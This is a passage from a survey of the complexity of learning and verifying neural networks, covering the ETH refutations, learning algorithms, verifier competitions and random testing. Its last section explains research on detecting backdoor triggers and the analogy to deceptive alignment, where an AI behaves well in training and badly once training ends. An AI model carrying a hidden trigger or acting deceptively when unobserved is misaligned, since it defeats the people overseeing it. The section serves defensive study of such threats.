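*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) shows why the gain is so slow. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into one about K tables of numbers. Each pair of tables shares a string of bits, and each table has one entry for every setting of its strings. The task is to multiply the matching entries, one from each table, and add up the products over all settings. With three tables, this means multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result, so fast matrix multiplication is faster than going through every setting.

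For more tables, the algorithm merges them in groups, then merges the results the same way. Each added level of merging squares the number of tables, K, and divides the exponent by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). Halving the exponent takes two added levels, which raise K to its fourth power.

Neither algorithm helps with any formula that a computer could store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's main algorithm simply tries every assignment for formulas with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

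Majdoddin compared the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm with those of the best earlier methods. When a formula has as many clauses as variables, the algorithm's proved time is better only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, a threshold his improvements reduce to about 2⁴²⁰. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. On general formulas, even his improved version needs about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables to gain an advantage. He also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can do so below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a figure based on his estimate of the running time's main term.

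### Which bounds on verification lose their premise

One of the lost bounds concerns total network size. Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and 2n + m neurons. A verifier that took only 2^(o(k + d)) steps on networks with k neurons and d inputs, where o(k + d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k + d, would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n + m)) steps. ETH ruled out 3-SAT algorithms this fast, but they now exist.

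The other concerns the number of inputs, d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* used ETH to show that no verifier can run in N^(o(d)) steps, where N is the size of the network. Under ETH, a verifier could not reduce the exponent from d to something like √d or d/log d. Weng and colleagues' explicit lower bound on the running time of approximating the smallest change that flips a network's output also rests on an assumption that no longer holds.

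These bounds may still hold. To use the new 3-SAT algorithms, a verifier would first have to encode weights and real-valued inputs as a formula, which would probably enlarge the problem by far more than the algorithms' speedup could offset.

### What can replace the hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0. This rules out an exponent of L^0.99 but allows L/√(log L), so the new algorithms are consistent with it.

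They also prove a rule for converting old bounds. Let s be the number of variables plus clauses in a 3-SAT formula. If an efficient reduction turns the formula into an instance of size at most about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on instances of size N. In Sälzer and Lange's reduction, the neurons and inputs together number 3n + m, which is at most 3s, so b = 1. So under SH, no verifier takes 2^((k + d)^0.99) steps, a bound whose exponent is only slightly weaker than the old one's.

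The bound on the number of inputs also still holds, with a small loss. The reduction divides the clauses of a formula into √s groups. For each group, it creates one vertex for every setting of the group's variables that satisfies the group's clauses, and it joins vertices from different groups if their settings agree on shared variables. A satisfying assignment then corresponds to a clique with one vertex from each group.

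Each group has at most about 3√s variables, so it has at most 2^(3√s) vertices. The clique construction described earlier turns this graph into a network with d = √s inputs. A verifier that took N^(d^0.9) steps would then solve 3-SAT in about 2^(O(√s·s^0.45)) = 2^(O(s^0.95)) steps, which SH rules out. Unlike ETH, SH does not rule out a verifier that takes N^(d/log d) steps.

A newer hypothesis of Szeider's recovers the full bound. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex in each row of a graph whose vertices are arranged in q rows and q columns. Trying every choice takes about q^q = 2^(q·log q) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm reduces the exponent q·log q by more than a constant factor.

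Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that this hypothesis would rule out finding a clique of size q among n vertices in n^(o(q)) steps, even with an extra factor that depends only on q. The verification network has one input per clique member, so the N^(o(d)) bound would follow. Nobody knows how to use the new 3-SAT algorithms to refute the hypothesis in general, but it has had only weeks of scrutiny.

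FPT ≠ W[1] is an older alternative to ETH. ETH implies it, so the failure of ETH removes one argument for it but does not make it false. If it holds, there is still no fixed-parameter algorithm for verification.

Molter shows that FPT ≠ W[1] can also yield the kind of bounds previously derived from ETH. Suppose we want to find a clique of five vertices in a graph with 2²⁰ vertices, about a million. Each vertex has a 20-bit number, so 100 true-or-false variables can describe a choice of five vertices, and clauses can rule out every pair not joined by an edge.

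An algorithm that solved such formulas in 2^(n/5) steps, times a polynomial in their length, would take 2²⁰ steps times that polynomial, which is a fixed power of the number of vertices. For cliques of size q, the exponent would have to be at most n/q. An exponent of o(n) would meet this bound for every q once n was large enough. If one could also compute how large n must be, the clique problem would have a fixed-parameter algorithm, contrary to the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1].

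The October algorithms do not contradict this bound, because they require clauses of a fixed length and the clauses here get longer as the graph grows. For verification, the bound adds nothing, since W[1]-hardness already rules out every running time of the form 2^(o(d)) times a polynomial.

### NP-hardness and P versus NP

The NP-hardness of verification requires only that 3-SAT have no polynomial-time algorithm, not that ETH hold, and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. Proving P = NP would require reducing their exponent from nearly n to a constant multiple of log n. Brunner and colleagues also consider intermediate outcomes, such as SH failing while 3-SAT still needs 2^(√n) steps. Verification would then still have no efficient general algorithm.

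P versus NP is still open. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October 2026, including work on the Unique Games Conjecture and faster matrix multiplication. None of these results settles P versus NP, nor do the two refutations of ETH that followed later that month.

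## 2019 to 2026: networks that can be learned or checked efficiently

The hardness proofs use networks with special structure, such as neurons that all share one weight vector or weights that encode a logic formula. Efficient algorithms exist for many networks without such structure. The newest, from October 2026, learn every network that has no biases and only positive output weights.

### Linearly independent weights

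Many algorithms for Gaussian inputs begin with averages that the learner can estimate from examples. Take a network without biases whose weight vectors w₁, …, w_k have length 1, and choose a direction u, also of length 1. For any even power p, the learner can estimate

M_p(u) = a₁(w₁·u)^p + … + a_k(w_k·u)^p

by multiplying each label by a fixed polynomial in u·x and averaging. For p = 4, she averages y·(t⁴ − 6t² + 3), where t = u·x, and divides the result by about −0.4.

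The second power does not identify the weights. If two neurons with output weight 1 point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), then M₂(u) is 1 for every u, and any other perpendicular pair gives the same values. The fourth power distinguishes these pairs, since M₄ is 1 along (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.54 along (0.6, 0.8). If the weight vectors are linearly independent, tensor decomposition, a standard method, splits the fourth-power sum into its terms in polynomial time.

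By 2019 researchers had efficient algorithms for linearly independent weights, but only for networks without biases. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) allowed biases and output weights of either sign. A bias b multiplies the neuron's term in the fourth-power average by a factor proportional to b² − 1, so neurons with a bias of 1 or −1 disappear from that average. In the fifth-power average the factor is proportional to b³ − 3b, which is nonzero at both values. The polynomials for consecutive powers are never zero at the same b, so every neuron appears in at least one of two consecutive averages.

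Very large biases cause a different problem. A neuron with a bias of 10 is active on practically every Gaussian input, so two such neurons together look like a single linear function, and no reasonable amount of data can separate them. The algorithm fits one linear function to all of them, which is enough for accurate predictions. The resulting network has at most two more neurons than the original.

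The running time grows as the weight vectors come closer to being linearly dependent, and requiring linear independence limits the network to at most d neurons. Awasthi and colleagues showed that their method works with more neurons, up to any fixed power of d, if the weights include small random perturbations.

### Few neurons

Other algorithms make no assumption about the weight vectors but become slow as the width k grows. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithms that allow output weights of either sign, the fastest of which takes (dk/ε)^(O(k)) steps, where ε is the permitted error. That is polynomial in d for three neurons but impractical for a hundred.

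If the output weights are all positive, the dimension matters less. The 2020 paper by Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues that contains one of the lower bounds for correlational queries also gives an algorithm for this case, with running time

poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)).

The first term comes from finding the subspace that contains all the weight vectors. Positivity makes this easy because M₂(u) is then a sum of nonnegative terms and is zero only if u is perpendicular to every weight vector. With mixed signs, the terms can cancel for every u, as they do in the oscillating networks from the lower bound.

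The second term comes from searching for the network inside that subspace. Each of the k weight vectors has k coordinates in the subspace, so the search covers k² numbers. Trying k/ε values for each number gives (k/ε)^(k²) combinations. For ten neurons and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰⁰ combinations, regardless of how few inputs the network has.

Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane later reduced the exponent from k² to log² k. In 2025 they found an algorithm that is polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε.

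### Positive output weights

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues, and Zheng (2026) in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, presented algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. Both apply to networks with no biases and positive output weights, even when the weight vectors are dependent or almost parallel.

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues first removes the linear part of the network. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. The algorithm finds the linear function by averaging y·x, then subtracts it. For f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the average of y·x is (½, ½), and subtracting (x₁ + x₂)/2 leaves (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. Reversing a weight vector w does not change |w·x|, so the algorithm then only needs to find the line along which each weight vector lies.

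To find these lines roughly, the algorithm picks a random probe direction u and estimates

Q(v) = a₁(w₁·u)^(2p)(w₁·v)² + … + a_k(w_k·u)^(2p)(w_k·v)².

It then computes the direction v in which Q is largest. Suppose two perpendicular weight vectors have equal output weights, with w₁·u = 0.6 and w₂·u = 0.3. With 2p = 20, the first term counts 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much as the second, so Q is largest almost exactly along w₁. Other probes give more weight to other neurons. A polynomial number of probes gives a list of vectors. For every neuron with a noticeable output weight, the list contains a vector within about 8 degrees of the line through that neuron's weight vector.

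High powers of w_i·u are difficult to estimate because they are so small. With 100 neurons, a typical w_i·u is about 0.1, and its 20th power is 10⁻²⁰. An algorithm with real-valued probes would therefore need slightly more than polynomially many examples, so this one uses probes with complex entries. In a simple case, the estimation error is proportional to u₁² + … + u_d². If the entries are real, every square is positive and the sum is about d. The squares of complex entries have random phases and mostly cancel, so the size of the sum is only about √d.

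The next stage refines each candidate v in the list. The algorithm discards examples at random so that the remaining inputs have only a tiny component along v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the true weight vector is (0.8, 0.6), shrinking the first coordinate to a hundredth of its usual size makes the neuron behave as if its weight vector were (0.008, 0.6). Running the rough search on these examples finds a direction close to (0, 1), which is the direction v has to turn. Each round reduces the remaining angles by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only like log(k/ε).

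The rounds also generate many useless candidates, which the algorithm removes by estimating M_p(v) for a large p. At p = 1,000, a neuron 1 degree away from v contributes 86% of its output weight, while one 10 degrees away contributes less than a millionth. The algorithm discards candidates with a very small M_p(v), since they are not close to any important neuron. It then keeps only one from each group of near-duplicates, so at most k remain, and fits their output weights by least squares.

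If the output weights could have either sign, two nearly parallel neurons might cancel in Q even though the difference between them mattered. The algorithm needs only correlational queries, so the 2020 lower bounds rule out extending it to every network with mixed signs. Requiring positive output weights also excludes the triangle wave used in the lattice proof. Each ReLU is convex, so a sum of them with positive output weights is too, as Zheng notes. The slope of such a sum never decreases along any line, so it cannot rise and then fall as a triangle wave does.

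Label noise alone does not make these networks hard to learn. In Zheng's main setting, the labels equal the output of a positive network on average, and the number of examples needed is proportional to one plus the noise variance. The learner returns a positive network with at most k + min(k, d) neurons, which is 20 if k = 10 and d = 100. A second algorithm accepts labels from any source. Its error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most about k³ times that of the best positive network with k neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors and a small additional error. For ten neurons that factor is 1,000, so the guarantee is useful only if a positive network fits the data very well.

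### Choosing the inputs

A learner who can choose the inputs does not need the output weights to be positive. In 2021, Chen and colleagues published an algorithm that learns from queries by looking for bends in the network's output along a random line. The difficult part is finding a bend, after which the change in the network's gradient there reveals a neuron's weights.

Earlier methods used binary search, comparing the slopes at the middle and the two ends of an interval and continuing in a half where the slopes differed. This fails for the three-neuron bump between 2 and 3, because the slope is 0 at −10, 0 and 10, so the search cannot tell which half contains the bump.

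Chen and colleagues instead divide the line into short intervals of equal length and compare the gradients at their midpoints. With intervals of length 0.1, the slopes along the bump are 0, then 1, then −1, then 0. The slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, which are the slopes of the three neurons multiplied by their output weights. Each difference between the gradients at two midpoints gives a candidate neuron, and linear regression finds a combination of candidates that matches the network.

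Some bends may be too close together for the intervals to separate. The proof shows that on a random line this happens only when the network contains a cluster of very similar neurons, which a much smaller network can approximate. The learner may therefore recover the wrong neurons and still predict accurately on average.

This method relies on the sharp bend of a ReLU. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, gave a query algorithm for any function of the form

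f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σ_n(v_n·x),

where each σ_i is an unknown function of one variable. The directions v_i are called features, a term from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. When there are more features than dimensions, they are said to be in superposition, and many researchers regard this as a serious obstacle to identifying them.

Liu's algorithm finds the features by locating the waves that make up f. Any reasonable function is a combination of waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A function of v·x needs only waves that travel along v, so all the waves in f travel along n directions. The algorithm uses queries to measure the total strength of the waves in a region of directions and frequencies. It discards regions where this strength is almost zero and subdivides the others until it has located each direction.

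The algorithm recovers every feature whose response σ_i is not nearly linear, up to a reversal of its direction. Linear responses do not determine the features, because x₁ + x₂ could come from two features along the axes or one along the diagonal. The algorithm also requires that no two features be nearly parallel and that no response be steeper than a limit L. Its running time is polynomial in L, n, d and the other parameters, and it tolerates small errors in the answers.

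The copy is accurate at every point of a chosen ball, while Chen and colleagues guarantee only a small average error. The steepness limit makes accuracy at every point possible, because a bump of width w can be at most Lw/2 high, so any bump narrow enough to be missed is too low to matter. Triangle waves meet these conditions too, since their neurons share one direction and form a single response. They are hard to learn from noisy random examples but easy to learn when the learner can choose the inputs and get accurate answers.

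### Checking one region at a time

An auditor who has the weights can check a bound by solving one linear program in each linear region. To find the regions, she starts with the permitted inputs as a single region and adds the neurons one by one. For each neuron, she uses linear programming to find which current regions its boundary crosses, and splits each of those in two.

A good test is the second of Bollig's small networks, which came within about 0.2 of the larger input at three sample points. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The neurons' boundaries then divide the square into three regions:

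| Region | Output minus the larger input | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ | 0.07 at (0, 0) |
| x₂ between 0.0885x₁ and x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | 0.07 at (0, 0) |
| x₂ ≤ 0.0885x₁ | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | 0.853 at (10, 0) |

At (10, 0) the network returns 10.853, an error more than four times as large as at any of the sample points. The third region is a thin wedge covering less than 5% of the square, so a few spot checks could easily miss it.

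The number of regions determines the running time. With k neurons and d inputs, the maximum is the number of ways to choose at most d of the k neurons. Fifty neurons make at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions in two dimensions, but about 1.3·10¹⁰ in ten. If each linear program takes a millisecond, solving one per region takes 1.3 seconds in two dimensions and five months in ten.

Injectivity is easier to check when there are few inputs. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues looks for an input where the active neurons' weight vectors do not span the whole input space, which would show that the layer is not injective. It builds up a list of neurons that it assumes are active:

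1. It sets aside every neuron whose weight vector is a combination of those on the list, since such a neuron adds no new information.
2. It uses linear programming to look for an input where the listed neurons are active and all the remaining ones are inactive. If one exists, the layer is not injective.
3. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron is active at every input still under consideration. By Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, some d + 1 of the remaining neurons are enough to guarantee this. The algorithm tries adding each of them to the list in turn.

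For the layer max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂), max(0, −x₁), no input makes all three neurons inactive. The algorithm might then assume that the second neuron is active. At (1, 2), only the second neuron is active, so the layer is not injective.

Each neuron added to the list contributes an independent direction, so the list never has more than d neurons. With at most d + 1 choices each time, the search has at most about (d+1)^d branches. For 1,000 neurons and four inputs, this is 625 branches, compared with up to 332 million regions. Checking a bound on the output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so a similar shortcut is unlikely for that problem.

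### Branch and bound

Practical verifiers use estimates that cover many regions at once instead of listing the regions. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1 for all the inputs being considered. The graph of max(0, z) then lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Replacing each neuron by such lines turns the network into a linear function that is never below the network's output, and its maximum is easy to compute. If this maximum is below the required bound, the bound is proved. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance by treating a neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other, and computes new lines for each half. This method is called branch and bound.

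The network built earlier from the unsatisfiable formula with three clauses shows how much this can save. On the unit square it computes

F(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − x₂.

Each absolute value is at most ½. Replacing the two remaining ReLU terms by lines of slope α and β gives

F ≤ 1 − α(1 − x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) − x₂.

The right-hand side can be as large as 1 when α = β = 0, but when α = β = ½ the inputs cancel and it equals ½. Choosing slopes of ½ therefore proves that F never exceeds ½, which is enough to show that the formula has no solution.

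Splitting the problem into two cases at x₁ = ½ gives the exact maximum. If x₁ is at most ½, then |x₁ − ½| is ½ − x₁, and the slopes α = 1 and β = 0 give F ≤ 0. If x₁ is at least ½, the slopes α = 0 and β = 1 also give F ≤ 0. These two cases replace the table of four corners, but in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with each additional neuron.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such tools perform. In each task, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit, often of two minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound verifier that optimizes the slopes and runs on a graphics card. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers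 built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (one hidden layer) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classifiers (one hidden layer) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
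| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only one pixel, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify. Many queries on the ACAS Xu networks now take about two seconds, whereas Reluplex sometimes needed hours in 2017.

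The logic benchmark uses nearly the same construction as the NP-hardness proofs. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, using at most 700 hidden neurons. Four tools solved all 100 tasks. Ordinary logic solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so this result does not conflict with NP-hardness.

The sentence classifiers are closer to practical use. They have 128 hidden neurons and sort sentences into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. Each task uses the smallest box that contains the numerical representations of a set of rewordings of a sentence. The goal is to determine whether the network puts every point of the box in the right class. The network did so for 418 boxes and failed to for the other 662.

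SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, follows the network's gradient to look for violations and never splits a problem into smaller ones. It found all 662 violations but proved only 161 of the 418 safe boxes to be safe. On this benchmark, violations were easy to find for anyone with the weights, and nearly all the extra work of the best tools went into proving that none existed.

Those proofs also require more trust, because the organizers can check counterexamples but not "safe" verdicts. They marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs for "safe" verdicts as a long-term goal.

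### Training a network to be checkable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to check. If a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always active and a verifier can treat it as linear. Replacing max(0, z) by

max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2

leaves the output unchanged, but each of the two new neurons is active for some inputs and inactive for others. One of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter, makes networks harder to verify by such rewriting. The top two tools still solved all 120 of its tasks, while the third-placed one solved 78%.

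In a common version of certified training, called interval bound propagation, the training program computes a range for each neuron that contains its value under every permitted change to the input. It then penalizes the network if these ranges allow a wrong answer. Training therefore favors weights for which these crude bounds are tight.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with a related method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correctly classified under any such change. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6% of the images. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and α,β-CROWN verified 35.5%, but 1.3% timed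 out.

Even this training leaves some hard cases. One benchmark consisted of 60 tasks from six such networks, chosen to include many on which α,β-CROWN had been slow or had timed out. The tool solved 38 of the 60. Making one of the CIFAR-10 networks wider raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

### What random tests can certify

Random testing works for a network of any size or design, and the auditor does not need the weights. If the network fails with probability p on a random input, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p tests without a single failure:

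| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If one test fails, the last figure rises to about 4.7 billion. For a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, three billion tests take seconds on a graphics card. Three billion one-minute driving simulations amount to 5,700 years of simulated driving.

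The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't protect against an adversary who searches for a failure. When a network has many input variables, even a fairly large region of failures can be practically impossible to find by random testing. Suppose a network with 30 input variables fails throughout a box that spans a tenth of the permitted range of each variable. A uniformly random input lands in that box with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the auditor would need about 3 × 10³⁰ tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

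The sentence classifiers also have 30 inputs, and one entrant, SobolBox, tested them without using their weights. It spread sample points evenly through each box and then searched near the most extreme outputs. It found 203 of the 662 failures, while the tools that followed the gradient found all or nearly all of them.

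## Whether hardness at depth two rules out auditing every useful class

Taken together, the hardness results seem to support a sweeping conclusion about auditing:

1. Every useful class of neural networks contains all the networks with one hidden layer.
2. No efficient algorithm can learn every one of these networks from examples.
3. No efficient algorithm can verify a bound on the output of every one of them, even with the weights in hand.
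4. So no auditor can check a useful class in the worst case, which would take one efficient procedure that gives the right answer for every network in the class.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument is strongest as a dilemma. If an auditor lacks the weights, she must infer the network's behavior from examples, and by premise 2 she will sometimes fail. If she has the weights, she faces the obstacle described in premise 3. A larger class is no easier to audit, because a procedure that works for every network in a class also works for every network in any subset of it.

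Extra layers make premise 3 more secure. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that, for every fixed h, deciding whether a network with h hidden layers ever gives a positive output is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. Each of the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contains the one before, and most complexity theorists believe each is strictly larger. In the proof for two or more hidden layers, the first layer decodes the inputs into true-or-false variables, and each later layer computes one level of ANDs or ORs. Each added layer therefore lets the network express a harder family of logic problems without more inputs.

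If premise 1 is true and P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can decide every bound for every network in a useful class. Premise 2 adds less to the dilemma than it appears to, because networks that are hard to learn are not necessarily hard to check.

### Hard to learn, easy to check

Two derivations from results already given show that neither kind of hardness implies the other. One uses the triangle-wave networks of Li and colleagues, which are hard to learn even weakly from Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy labels if GapSVP is hard. All the neurons in such a network share one weight vector, γw, so the output depends only on the number t = γ(w·x). An auditor who has the weights can check a bound on a box in two steps:

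1. She finds the smallest and largest values of t on the box. For each input she takes one end of its range or the other, depending on the sign of its weight.
2. She evaluates the network at those two values of t and at every bend between them, as for any network with one input.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 5, then t = 3x₁ + 4x₂. When both inputs lie between 0 and 0.03, t runs from 0 to 0.21. The wave rises steadily over that interval, so the largest output is 0.21 and a bound of 0.22 holds. If the inputs may go up to 0.05, t reaches 0.35 and passes the peak at ¼, where the output is 0.25, so the bound fails. Checking a bound for a network with 402 neurons takes at most 404 evaluations, however many inputs the network has. The learner's only difficulty is finding w, which the auditor can read directly from the network.

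The same idea applies to more than one direction. If the weight vectors of a one-hidden-layer network span only two dimensions, the auditor has no more linear regions to check with a million inputs than with two.

### Easy to learn, hard to check

The other derivation uses the cut networks of Froese and colleagues, f(x) = sum of c_ij·|x_i − x_j|. A learner given this form but not the coefficients c_ij can compute every |x_i − x_j| from the input. The label is a weighted sum of these values, so linear regression finds the coefficients.

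With three inputs, three examples are enough. If f(5, 2, 0) = −5, f(0, 1, 3) = −7 and f(2, 0, 1) = 0, then

3c₁₂ + 5c₁₃ + 2c₂₃ = −5, c₁₂ + 3c₁₃ + 2c₂₃ = −7, 2c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃ = 0,

and the only solution is c₁₂ = 2, c₁₃ = −1, c₂₃ = −3. A network with 60 inputs has 1,770 such weights. If the labels are noisy, regression on m examples adds an average squared error of about 1,770/m times the noise variance, so 177,000 examples bring it down to about 1% of that variance.

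A learner who has recovered every c_ij exactly is in the same position as an auditor who holds the weights. Deciding whether the network's output exceeds 0 anywhere on the unit cube is still NP-hard.

This learner knew the features in advance, but efficient algorithms can learn some cut networks without that knowledge. If every edge of a graph has weight 1, the network has no biases and only positive output weights, so the October 2026 algorithms learn it from Gaussian inputs. Its maximum on the unit cube is the number of edges in the graph's largest cut, which is 2 for a triangle because no cut separates all three pairs of vertices. Finding this number for a given graph is NP-hard.

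Premise 2 therefore matters only to some auditors who lack the weights. An auditor who can query the network can learn it efficiently, at least to a small average error. Even an auditor with only a record of past examples may not need a predictor. If she wants to know how often the output exceeds a bound on ordinary inputs, she can count the cases in the record.

### Learning and detecting a hidden trigger

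Some audit questions are more closely tied to learning. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can tell that a particular input sets off a backdoor. They consider functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1, and define the problem by a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
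2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which. She sees the function's full description.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. It is efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, a polynomial-time strategy does so whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ).

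The defender needs the trigger x* to be random and unknown to the attacker at the start. With the class of functions that equal 1 on exactly one bit string, an attacker who knew x* from the start could let f be 1 only at x* and f* be 1 only at some other random string. In both cases the defender would see a function that equals 1 at a random string, along with an unrelated random input, so she could only guess.

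If computing time is unlimited, how confidently a defender can audit a class depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or ½ if that is larger. The defender repeatedly learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples and takes the majority vote of the copies' outputs on the suspicious input. She raises the alarm if the function she was given has a different output on that input.

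With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each copy can use about 200,000 examples. The chance that these include an input where f and f* differ is at most about 20%. Copies whose examples include no such input are trained on exactly the labels f would have given, so they usually predict f's answer at the trigger. With enough votes, the proof's bound on the chance of failure is about 1.5%.

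The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, but if a class is efficiently learnable under all distributions, an efficient learner can replace it, so the class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if all parties can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ essentially random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose an f* close to f, and the defender wins easily.

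Decision trees are a more natural case where defense is faster than any learning algorithm. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defender checks only that leaf's depth. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, about 0.1%.

Now let ε be 2⁻⁴⁰. The trigger follows a path to a leaf in f and another in f*, and the two functions disagree on every input that follows both paths. If the depths of the two leaves added up to less than 40, such inputs would make up more than 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs, which the rules forbid. The leaf in f almost always has depth 19 or less, so the leaf in f* has depth 21 or more. Flagging every input that reaches depth 20 therefore catches the trigger about 99.9% of the time and rarely flags anything else.

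Some rare internal events are harder to see. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas that differ only on the input 11…10, even though every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting that formula in a simpler form exposes the rare event. A defense that inspects a model's workings may therefore have to reorganize them first.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker changes the circuit's answer on a single input, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

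That theorem does not apply to networks with one hidden layer, because it requires circuits powerful enough to run obfuscated programs. The hardness of learning these networks does not rule out defending them either, since a class can be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Such circuits can add, multiply and compare whole numbers, so a positive answer would also cover one-hidden-layer networks with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output.

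It is harder to tell whether someone tampered with a model at all than whether one input is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some altered random one-hidden-layer networks are indistinguishable from unaltered ones.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains where the analogy fails. A deceptive system would recognize its opportunity by reasoning rather than wait for a random trigger. Learning a fresh copy of the system might also reproduce the deception, since ordinary learning caused it.

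### Worst cases and trained networks

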